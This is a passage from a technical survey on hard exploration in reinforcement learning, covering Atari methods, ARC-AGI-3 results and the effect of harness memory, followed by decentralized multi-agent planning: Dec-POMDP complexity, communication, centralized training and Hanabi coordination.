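Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the result in the last row with a new algorithm that combines both kinds of access. Resets supply observations from every part of the environment, and by returning to the same observation repeatedly, the learner can see how different actions turn out from there. Two observations that lead to the same results can then share an entry in a small model, even if the learner never identifies their hidden states. The learner uses this model to estimate the value of every policy on its list, so it can learn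 without first guessing a whole sequence correctly.

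## Progress on hard-exploration games

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches an underground temple for treasure. To earn the first points, the player must reach a key in the opening room through a long series of well-timed moves down ladders, across a rope and over a rolling skull. The player usually loses a life after one mistake. Random play almost never reaches the key, so the game has a long effective horizon. Researchers have long used it as a practical counterpart of the combination lock.

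*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) reports that DQN scored zero on this game in 2015, although it had succeeded on many other Atari games. DQN explored by ε-greedy, which is no better than guessing until the first reward arrives. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, averaged 544 points after 25 million steps. The human reference score is 4,753, according to *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025).

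### Novelty bonuses

The next methods rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. In 2018, an agent using random network distillation, the bonus that helped standard algorithms open 25-step locks, scored 8,152 points. Two years later, DeepMind's Agent57 combined a bonus for states new in the current game with one for states new across all of training. It was the first program to beat the human reference score on all 57 games in the standard Atari benchmark.

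Carlson estimates that training of this kind takes tens of billions of frames, and ten billion frames are more than five years of continuous play. Agent57's successor, MEME (2022), needed about 200 times less experience than Agent57 to pass the human scores, and it reached 9,429 points on Montezuma's Revenge.

Bonuses also have a weakness that Carlson calls detachment. The bonus for an area shrinks as the agent visits it, so the agent may leave before it has fully explored the area. When returning would be useful, it may no longer be able to find its way back.

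### Returning to saved states

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids detachment by keeping an archive of the states it has reached. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a state from the archive, favouring those it has rarely visited or chosen.
2. Restore the game to that state.
3. Explore from there for a short time.
4. Save any new kind of state, or a better route to an old one.

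Go-Explore keeps the part of a solution that works and searches only for what comes next, the same idea that made the simple lock easy. It averaged 43,791 points when it grouped states by the look of the screen alone. When it used hand-made features, such as which room the player was in and how many keys they held, it averaged more than 650,000 points, about 15 times as many.

The archive yields successful runs, but not a policy that can play from the beginning. To train one, Go-Explore uses the backward algorithm, which starts training near the end of a successful run and moves the starting point back as the agent improves, much as in PSDP. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen had already used this algorithm in 2018 with a single human demonstration, and scored 74,500.

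*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) replaced the archive with a tree search called GowU. GowU runs four groups of copies of the game in parallel. Each copy plays for a few steps, mostly repeating one random action. Copies that lose a life then restart from the surviving copy in their group with the highest score or, if scores are tied, the least familiar state. If every copy has died, each goes back to an earlier checkpoint. GowU measures familiarity with random network distillation but does not train a policy to seek out unfamiliar states. When the researchers removed the familiarity test, exploration failed.

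GowU found runs that averaged 98,249 points in 400 million frames, or about 77 days of play. Policies trained on those runs with the backward algorithm averaged 196,312. These policies do not need saved states, and they work even though the game ignores a quarter of their choices and repeats the previous action. Training them took far more frames than the search.

The table also includes Pitfall!, a jungle game with 255 rooms and very few rewards, and BYOL-Hindsight, a novelty bonus designed to handle randomness better.

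| Method | Year | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Special help while exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | – | 4,753 | 6,464 | – |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 544 | −7 | None |
| Random network distillation | 2018 | 8,152 | −3 | None |
| Go-Explore | 2021 | 43,791 | 6,945 | Saved states, no randomness |
| MEME | 2022 | 9,429 | 7,821 | None |
| BYOL-Hindsight | 2023 | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | None |
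| GowU | 2026 | 196,312 | 101,972 | Saved states, loss of life treated as failure |

Saved states are a big advantage, but they can't explain everything, because Go-Explore also had them and did worse on Pitfall! than MEME. Mhammedi and Cohan also gave GowU some game-specific help by switching off the Pitfall! timer during the search and adding a rule to stop GowU from exploiting a bug in Montezuma's Revenge.

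Better exploration signals help only in environments with the right structure. Carlson's method, TopoExplore, adds a bonus to Go-Explore for states on the edge of a region that the agent has surrounded but never entered. In 189 test worlds, many with closed chambers, TopoExplore found the goal in 167 and Go-Explore in 152. The bonus did not change the score on Montezuma's Revenge, where such regions are rare.

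### What people bring to a new game

People playing Montezuma's Revenge for the first time can guess that the key opens a door and that the skull is dangerous. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, a 2018 paper by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, measured how much such knowledge helps players. The researchers changed the appearance of a simple platform game but kept its rules. Some versions replaced familiar objects with plain coloured blocks, and others made objects hard to tell from the background. The time people needed to finish rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20 when the changes made enough of their prior knowledge unusable. General assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating, were critical.

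Prior knowledge helps a player by making useful actions likely from the start, just as good coverage helps a language model in reinforcement learning. But even the slowed-down players learned far faster than the Atari programs, since twenty minutes of play is only 72,000 frames.

### Knowing the goal without reaching it

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, learn much of this knowledge from their training data. In September 2025, Sasso and colleagues tested whether it was enough. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o four recent frames of an Atari game and asked it to choose an action. The model scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and −158 on Pitfall!. It correctly identified goals such as fetching the key or jumping over a pit, but it could not time its moves. In Venture, it did not even recognize which object on the screen was the player.

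GPT-4o did much better when the controls were simple. In Freeway, where the player mostly has to move up across a road, it scored 21 points without any practice, while Rainbow scored 8 after 250,000 steps. Sasso and colleagues call the mismatch between the model's understanding and its play a "knowing-doing gap".

That result is a poor guide to current models because GPT-4o was already more than a year old and the test gave it no memory beyond the four frames. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed by July 2026 using only images of the screen. But Pokémon battles are turn-based, so this does not show that the gap has closed for games that need split-second timing.

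### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests exploration without testing reflexes (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). It consists of 135 original turn-based games, of which 25 are public. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

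The games rely on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents that act with a purpose. They avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols, such as a picture of a key or green for "go". Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent finding out how the game works. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, its score for the level is

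(h / a)²,

up to a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and a run on a level ends after five times the human median. Thinking and calculation don't count as actions.

The baseline is roughly the median for people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. The average person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

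Scores on the semi-private set of 55 games rose quickly, as the table shows. The July score for Claude Opus 5 alone was almost four times the previous record.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
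| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

A harness is the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act. The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness but lists GPT-6's provider-adapter score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's perfect score also used an adapter. Many smaller models still do badly. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%.

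GPT-6 Astra also needed less experience than people did. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

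Some of the improvement may come from training on similar games. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour numbering even though it was not in the prompt. To make this less likely, the foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics. A model could still benefit from general practice at puzzle games, but it could not solve the private games just by memorizing solutions to the public ones.

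### Memory and the two harnesses

Astra's two September scores come from the same model playing the same games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. The official harness at that time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and short notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for only about 42 frames of 4,096 cells each. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

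The theory of POMDPs helps explain why memory matters so much here. The hidden part of the state is the set of rules, which does not change during the game. A player may discover a rule in the first level and need it again in the fifth, long after the evidence has left the screen. As in Battleship, a short window of recent observations is therefore not enough.

Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort support this explanation:

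| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter. Without the adapter, the model did best when it reasoned the most before each action, probably because it had to reconstruct so much. In the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

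Memory may not explain the whole difference between the harnesses. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the standard harness also puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to rely on written notes might lose less performance.

Whether the adapter score is a fair measure of the model depends on what the adapter adds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. An early experiment shows that gains from such a harness may not carry over from one game to another. A harness from Duke University, developed on three public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The adapter,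 by contrast, gives the model no strategy for playing, and it helped across almost the whole set.

### From wrong analogies to symbolic notes

Memory is useful only if the model stores the right conclusions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from earlier in 2026 and found that the two models often identified what an action did but failed to work out the general rule. They also misidentified the new games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

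Winning a level could even reinforce a model's wrong theory of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 solved the first level in 37 actions because its mistaken idea of how clicks worked happened to succeed there. The second level required the real rule, but the model kept to its theory and never recovered. Prior knowledge speeds up exploration when it fits the environment and can otherwise slow it down.

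Later models wrote more precise theories. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. Astra developed a compact shorthand for each game. Its notes recorded the positions of objects and controls, the lengths of moving parts and the order of planned moves, such as extending one part to length 3, then retracting another to length 2.

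When Astra could run code, it turned such theories into programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize's human testers had no such tools, so this run is not a fair comparison with people, but it clearly shows Astra's method of building a model of the environment, checking it against observations and searching it for a plan.

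This approach saves actions because each test can rule out many possible sets of rules at once. If a player starts with 1,000 possible sets and each test eliminates half of those that remain, ten tests are enough to find the right one. In a deterministic game, a single result can answer a question about the rules, and the player can work out the rest of the plan without taking more actions in the game.

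Most of Astra's reasoning is hidden, so the notes don't prove that it reasons this way throughout, but they do fit how it plays. ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally finishes in about as few actions as a person would.

### Why the scores contradict no lower bound

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to resist blind search. The ARC Prize Foundation aimed for random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for the easy opening levels. It also required that ordinary people be able to finish each game, usually within about 20 minutes. Together these rules select games that players can solve by reasoning from a few experiments but rarely by guessing.

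A game that worked like a combination lock would not pass the second test. It might open only after ten exact clicks, chosen at random, and give no feedback until the last one. With 4,096 cells to choose from for each click, there would be about 10³⁶ possible sequences, and better memory or notes would not help a player find the right one. The foundation would have discarded this game because no tester could have solved it.

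Astra's success therefore shows that the games have structure a model can discover and use. The theorems about combination locks still hold, because they concern environments without that structure. But the success did disprove ARC Prize's forecast, made before the launch, that AI would need many more actions than people even in games it could solve.

ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike many real tasks. If actions had random effects, a player would have to repeat each experiment to learn the same rule.

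## Coordination without shared information

A single agent can act on everything it has observed, but members of a team often have to act on only part of what the team knows. For example, two radio transmitters on a shared channel lose both messages if they send at the same moment, and neither can see whether the other has a message waiting. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) uses this example and also mentions planetary rovers and sensor networks.

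### Dec-POMDPs and Dec-MDPs

A decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) is a POMDP controlled by several agents with a common reward. At each step, every agent chooses an action. The combination of actions determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state, and each agent then gets its own observation. An agent's local policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might make. A joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent. One program can compute the joint policy in advance, but each agent then acts using only its own observations.

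A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' observations, taken together, always identify the state. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) gives the example of two robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position but can't see the other, and a robot sometimes stays where it is when it tries to move. The two positions make up the full state, but neither robot knows both.

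### Why separation adds hardness

Suppose a charger is behind the left door or the right door, with equal probability. Opening either door takes two robots. They earn 10 if they both push the correct door and nothing otherwise. Each robot gets one private sensor reading, which is right 80% of the time, and they can't communicate.

Say the first robot's reading is "right". If its partner follows its own reading, pushing the right door has an expected reward of 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4, and pushing the left door has 1.6. If its partner always pushes the left door, pushing the right door has an expected reward of 0, and pushing the left door has 2. The robot's belief about the charger is the same in both cases, but its best action differs because it depends on what the partner would do after each possible reading.

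If one robot's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes its partner's observations. A planner could therefore improve one policy at a time, but it might stop at a pair of policies that is not the best. For example, if both robots always push the left door, they earn 5 on average and neither can do better by changing alone, even though they would earn 6.4 if both followed their readings.

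In longer tasks, a robot also has to consider what its partner expects it to do, and so on. Seuken and Zilberstein describe a model that represents these beliefs about beliefs explicitly, but finding even an approximate solution takes doubly exponential time. As of 2005, nobody had found a compact summary for separated agents that serves the same purpose as a single agent's belief.

Without such a summary, a policy has to cover whole histories. With two actions, two observations and five steps, an agent can have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different histories when it chooses an action. It therefore has 2³¹ policies, or about 2 billion, and a pair of agents has 2⁶², or about 5 × 10¹⁸. In general, *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) gives the number of joint policies as

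a^( N(o^τ − 1)/(o − 1) )

for N agents with a actions and o observations each, over τ steps. With ten steps instead of five, the pair has about 10⁶¹⁶ joint policies.

The number of policies can't fully explain the difficulty, because a central controller that saw both agents' observations and chose both actions would have even more policies, 4³⁴¹ or about 10²⁰⁵ for five steps. Its problem is easier because it can choose the best action after each history separately, which is how the depth-first search for POMDPs uses little memory. A separated agent must take the same action whatever its partner has seen, so the planner can't choose an action in one branch of the search without affecting others.

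### The tiling problem

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for two agents is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. This is true even for Dec-MDPs. (The conference version of the paper had needed at least three agents for that case.)

Membership in NEXP is easier to prove than hardness. With such a horizon, a joint policy is at most exponentially long, so a nondeterministic algorithm can guess one and calculate its expected reward in exponential time.

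The hardness proof is a reduction from the tiling problem. An instance gives the width of a square board, a set of tile types, and rules for which tiles may be horizontal or vertical neighbours. The problem is to decide whether tiles of these types can fill the board without breaking a rule, given that one corner must have a particular tile. This problem is NEXP-complete because the width is written in binary, so 21 digits can describe a board with 2²⁰ squares on each side, or about a trillion squares in all.

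Take a board with two columns and two rows. Neighbouring tiles must have different colours, and the corner at column 0, row 0 must be white. The only solution is this one:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | Black | White |
| **Row 0** | White | Black |

### Questioning two agents about one board

The reduction builds a Dec-MDP that questions two agents about the board. Each square has an address made of bits, which here are one bit for the column and one for the row. The questioning goes through five phases:

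1. **Select.** The environment randomly picks one bit of each agent's future address and fixes its value. Say it picks the row bit for both agents and sets both to 0. Each agent sees the bit picked for its partner, but not which of its own bits the environment picked.
2. **Generate.** Each agent receives a random address that matches its selected bit. Agent 1 gets column 0, row 0, and agent 2 gets column 1, row 0. The environment keeps only the selected bits.
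3. **Query.** Each agent names a tile for its own square. If both have memorized the solution, agent 1 answers "white" and agent 2 answers "black".
4. **Echo.** The agents repeat their addresses bit by bit, and a mistake in a selected bit gives a reward of −1. The environment uses the repeated bits to track whether the squares are identical, neighbouring or neither, and whether both are the special corner.
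5. **Test.** The reward is −1 if the two answers break a rule. On identical squares the tiles must match, and on neighbouring squares they must be allowed neighbours. Otherwise the reward is 0.

The echo phase keeps the Dec-MDP small. On the board with a trillion squares, an environment that stored both addresses would need at least 2⁸⁰ states, and a reduction that wrote them all out would be far too slow. Because the agents repeat their addresses, the environment can compare them with very little memory. An agent doesn't know which of its bits the environment will check, so it has to repeat them all correctly to be sure of avoiding a penalty. The echo comes after the query, so the agents can't use the comparison when they choose their tiles.

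If the board has a solution, the agents can agree on it in advance and always earn 0. Adding a rule that black may never be immediately to the left of white leaves the small board with no solution, because the top row breaks that rule. Any joint policy then incurs a penalty in at least one of the 64 equally likely combinations of selected bits and addresses, so the best expected reward is at most −1/64. A planner that can tell whether the agents can earn 0 can thus tell whether the board has a solution.

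The agents might try to cheat by giving different answers about a square depending on the bit they see of the partner's address. This fails whenever that bit matches the corresponding bit of the agent's own address, because the partner may then have the same square. The two agents must give the same answer in all such cases, so these answers define a single board. Neighbouring squares always share at least one address bit, so the test can also detect any broken rule on that board.

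For a board n squares wide, where n is a power of 2, the questioning takes 4 log₂ n + 4 steps. That is 8 steps for the small board and only 84 for the board with a trillion squares. But the joint policy for those 84 steps has to specify a tile for every square.

At every step, each part of the state is visible to at least one agent. If the agents could pool their observations, they would face an MDP, which takes polynomial time to solve. In these instances, all the hardness comes from the agents' inability to pool what they see.

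### Hardness that depends on no conjecture

This intractability does not depend on a conjecture, unlike that of finite-horizon POMDPs, because P provably differs from NEXP. Even if P equaled NP, Dec-POMDPs and Dec-MDPs would remain intractable, although EXP would then equal NEXP and the worst case would take only exponential time. Most theorists believe that EXP and NEXP differ, in which case the worst case takes more than exponential time.

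Most teams can make some mistakes and still succeed, but in the tiling game the agents need consistent answers to up to a trillion questions, and a single flaw in their plan counts as failure.

With an infinite horizon, Dec-POMDPs and Dec-MDPs are both undecidable because they include the undecidable POMDP problem. Bernstein and colleagues show this for Dec-MDPs by adding a second agent that sees the full state but can't affect anything. The two agents together then observe the full state, but the first agent still has only its own partial observations.

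### Hardness of approximation

The tiling reduction does not rule out near-optimal planning. On the board with a trillion squares, if both agents repeat their addresses correctly but always name the tile required in the corner, they can lose only when they get neighbouring squares in the order the environment checks. This happens about twice in a trillion attempts.

According to Goldman and Zilberstein, *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) showed that even approximating the best joint policy of a Dec-MDP is NEXP-hard.

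They model agents as the provers in a multi-prover interactive proof, in which a checker with limited computing power questions provers who have unlimited power but can't talk to each other. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved around 1990 that such proofs can verify a "yes" answer to any problem in NEXP. If the answer is "yes", the provers can convince the checker, and if it is "no", they almost always fail. The gap between their chances of success in the two cases is much wider than in the tiling game, and similar to the gap that Shamir's theorem supplied for single agents.

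### Communication

Sharing information can remove the extra hardness completely. In the example with the heavy doors, the first robot could send its reading to the second, and both could follow it. Their expected reward would rise from 6.4 to 8, so the message is worth sending if doing so reduces the reward by less than 1.6.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) proves that sharing every observation is optimal when messages are free and instant. An agent that knows all the observations can work out what its partners would have said under any other communication policy, so sharing everything loses no information. The team then acts like a single agent solving a POMDP, or an MDP if the combined observations identify the state.

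When sending messages reduces the agents' reward, the problem is still NEXP-complete in general, because the penalty may be so high that the agents should never send any, which leaves the planner with the original problem. Agents can also communicate through their actions. For instance, two robots might agree to meet at one place if the second sees the first at a certain spot, and at another place otherwise. Choosing such signals is already part of solving a general Dec-POMDP.

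Having many agents makes planning difficult even when communication is free. Thirty agents with two actions each have about a billion joint actions, and the transition table has to cover all of them. Planning time is polynomial in the size of that table, not in the number of agents.

### Independent agents

Goldman and Zilberstein identified another way to lower the complexity. In the example of robots meeting on a grid, neither robot's actions affect where the other goes or what it sees, but the reward depends on both. A robot therefore learns nothing about its partner from its own past positions, and its best move depends only on its current position and the time. With 100 positions and 50 steps, its policy is a table of 5,000 entries. An algorithm can guess two such tables and check them in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

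Coordinating a team without shared information is also NP-hard, even when the decision takes a single step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved this in 1982 for two agents, one with at least two actions and the other with at least three.

The meeting problem becomes tractable if there is only one possible meeting place and every move has the same cost. Each robot then takes its own fastest route. With several possible places, a delayed robot might do better to head for a different one, but its partner wouldn't know it had changed course. If changing course never helps, the planner can solve the problem separately for each meeting place and choose the best.

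The improvement can disappear if the agents' dynamics are linked. *Complexity of Decentralized Control* (Allen and Zilberstein, 2009) proved that Dec-MDPs are still NEXP-complete when each agent has a separate reward but the agents can affect each other's states or observations. The same is true when agents interact only through particular events, such as one robot finishing a job that another must wait for. But the proof requires the number of these links to grow in proportion to the number of states. If it grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, the complexity falls to the level of NP.

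The table summarizes the finite-horizon results.

| What the agents can do | Combined observations identify the state | Combined observations leave it uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Send no messages | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Send messages at a cost | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Send free, instant messages | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Send no messages, but move and observe independently | NP-complete | Open in 2004 |

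### Delayed and partial sharing

Many real teams share some information, but with a delay. Cars in one fleet, for example, might exchange reports on road conditions shortly after making them. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) studies such cases by separating what all the agents know from what each knows privately.

At each step, the planner uses the common information to choose a rule for each agent about how to act on its private information. If agents share everything after one step, an agent's only private information is its latest observation. Each robot in front of the heavy doors has four possible rules: follow the reading, do the opposite, always push left or always push right. The planner can then run value iteration with the common information in place of the state.

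The common information keeps growing, so exact methods of this type still take exponential time, as *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) notes. Liu and Zhang keep only a recent window of it. This works if the agents' combined observations are informative enough in the sense of γ-observability, even if no single agent's are. For several standard ways of sharing information, their algorithm then takes quasipolynomial time. Informative observations and shared information are both necessary in general, because the problem is PSPACE-hard with only one of them.

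Their method also assumes that the common information has the same meaning whatever policies the agents have followed. This assumption fails if, for example, a robot sees its partner turn left but doesn't know what the partner observed, because what the robot can infer from the turn then depends on the partner's policy.

The quasipolynomial guarantee applies to an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone. Two robots that always push the left door are in equilibrium, although they could do better if both followed their readings. Finding the best pair of rules is NP-hard in general, even for a single step. With two actions and 50 possible readings, each agent has 2⁵⁰ possible rules, so there are about 10³⁰ pairs.

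If the problem has more structure, a planner can approximate the best joint policy in quasipolynomial time. For example, it can do so if one agent always knows everything the other knows, because the planner can then optimize their rules one after the other. When both agents share their observations one step late, Liu and Zhang instead require the state to divide into separate parts, one per agent, each with its own dynamics, observations and rewards.

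The running time increases quickly with the delay because it depends on the number of possible private histories. With ten possible observations per step, an agent has 1,000 possible private histories after a delay of three steps and a billion after nine. The guarantee therefore holds only if the delay grows no faster than the logarithm of the task's length.

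## How teams of agents coordinate in practice

Working systems rarely compute an optimal joint policy for a Dec-POMDP, a problem that is NEXP-complete even over short horizons. Instead, engineers search among simple policies or train the agents together in a simulator. When the agents are language models, engineers usually let them exchange messages and often put one agent in charge.

### Solvers on small benchmarks

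In Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent opens a door or listens, and what it hears may be wrong. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) gives the best expected reward as 5.19 for three steps and 4.80 for four. (A longer task can be worth less because even listening has a small penalty.)

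Early exact solvers could plan only a few steps ahead. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) cut the time for four-step Dec-Tiger from a few hours to 72 seconds. It also solved five steps of a problem about two transmitters sharing a radio channel in 25 seconds, which had taken the previous method more than a day.

Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, reached 100 steps by giving up the guarantee of optimality. In their policies, an agent's action depends on at most its last three observations, and their search discards unpromising partial policies. To see how much reward this could lose, they calculate an upper bound on the reward by solving an easier version of the problem, in which the agents periodically learn the true state. The table shows the best policy from any solver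 in their comparison.

| Problem | Steps | Random play | Best policy found | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | −4,622.2 | 170.9 | 206.4 |
| Meeting on a grid | 50 | 12.2 | 40.5 | 47.2 |
| Box pushing | 100 | −120.5 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | −122.7 | 249.9 | 265.7 |

In box pushing, two robots move boxes around a grid, and the large box moves only if both push it at the same time. The best policy is within 1% of the upper bound. A leading exact solver could not compute a bound for more than 10 steps.

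These results reflect the benchmarks more than Dec-POMDPs in general. Dec-Tiger has only two states, compared with 100 in the small version of box pushing, yet *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* found that Dec-Tiger is harder in one respect, because its agents have to remember what they heard. Agents in the box-pushing and Mars problems do well by reacting to what they currently see.

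Other solvers scale by assuming more about the problem. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) requires actions and observations to be deterministic, so that only the starting state is uncertain. Its solver plans for one agent at a time while the others' policies stay fixed, so the agents, like the two robots that always push the left door, can get stuck with a suboptimal joint policy.

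### Training together, acting separately

When a problem is too large for tables of probabilities, engineers turn to reinforcement learning. The most common approach for cooperative teams is centralized training for decentralized execution, according to Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. The agents may use any information while they learn, but each must act on its own observations afterwards. One widely used version works like this:

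1. Each agent has a policy network that takes only its own observations and produces a probability for each action.
2. The agents play through the task in a simulator, which records the true state and everything the agents saw and did.
3. A separate network, the central critic, learns from these full records to predict the team's reward.
4. If the team earns more than the critic predicted, training makes each agent's recent actions more likely. If it earns less, training makes them less likely.
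5. When training ends, the engineers discard the critic and give each agent its own policy.

The two robots from the previous section earn 10 if they both push the door that hides the charger. Suppose they still push doors at random and the charger is on the right. The critic knows both facts and predicts a reward of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If both robots get the reading "right" and push right, they earn 7.5 more than predicted, so each becomes more likely to follow that reading in future, without ever needing to know where the charger is.

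Giving each agent its own policy avoids a network that chooses for the whole team. With five agents and ten actions each, that network would have to compare 100,000 joint actions, while five separate policies have 50 outputs in total. However, training is not generally guaranteed to find the best joint policy.

### StarCraft and Dota 2

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, released in 2019, became the standard test for these methods. Each unit in a small battle has its own agent, which sees only what is near that unit. By 2021, Chao Yu and colleagues had used PPO with a central critic to win more than 90% of battles on most of the 23 maps. A year later, "SMACv2", which introduced a revised version of the test, reported that agents could win some battles on many of the original maps while observing only the current time step. On those maps, a fixed schedule of actions was often good enough,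 so high scores were weak evidence that the agents could cope with hidden information.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 at Dota 2, a video game for teams of five. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. Five copies of one neural network each controlled one character and made around 20,000 decisions per game. However, Dota 2 shows players what their teammates can see, so the copies had nearly identical observations. This made their problem much closer to a single agent's than to the tiling game.

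### Hanabi and private conventions

In the card game Hanabi, players must act on different information because each sees everyone's cards except their own. They can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colour or rank. The team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25.

Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves do very well. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), one such agent averaged 23.99 points with its own copy. Human pairs averaged 23.09 over 101,096 games in the dataset described in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025).

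Part of the agents' success comes from private conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of two agents that use the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". The choice of blue is arbitrary, and another training run might produce red instead. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), 30 training runs with different random starting points on a tiny version of the card game Hanabi led to incompatible conventions.

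Researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, to measure how much worse agents do with unfamiliar partners. One agent scored 23.99 when paired with itself but 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed. The second score overstates how well such agents typically do in cross-play, because the researchers had picked this agent for its cross-play score.

A Dec-POMDP solver would not fix this. The Dec-POMDP model assumes that one program chooses every agent's policy, and even a perfect joint policy can fail if one agent is paired with a partner that follows a different one.

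Other-Play, introduced in the 2020 paper, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) explains that one of the two players sees the colours in a random permutation that changes every game. The agents then can't give "blue" a private meaning, because one may see red where the other sees blue. The order of ranks stays fixed, and agents trained this way tend to hint a card's rank to show that it is playable. An Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points when paired with people who knew the game but were not experts. This was significantly better than the self-play agent, but still far below what experienced human pairs score.

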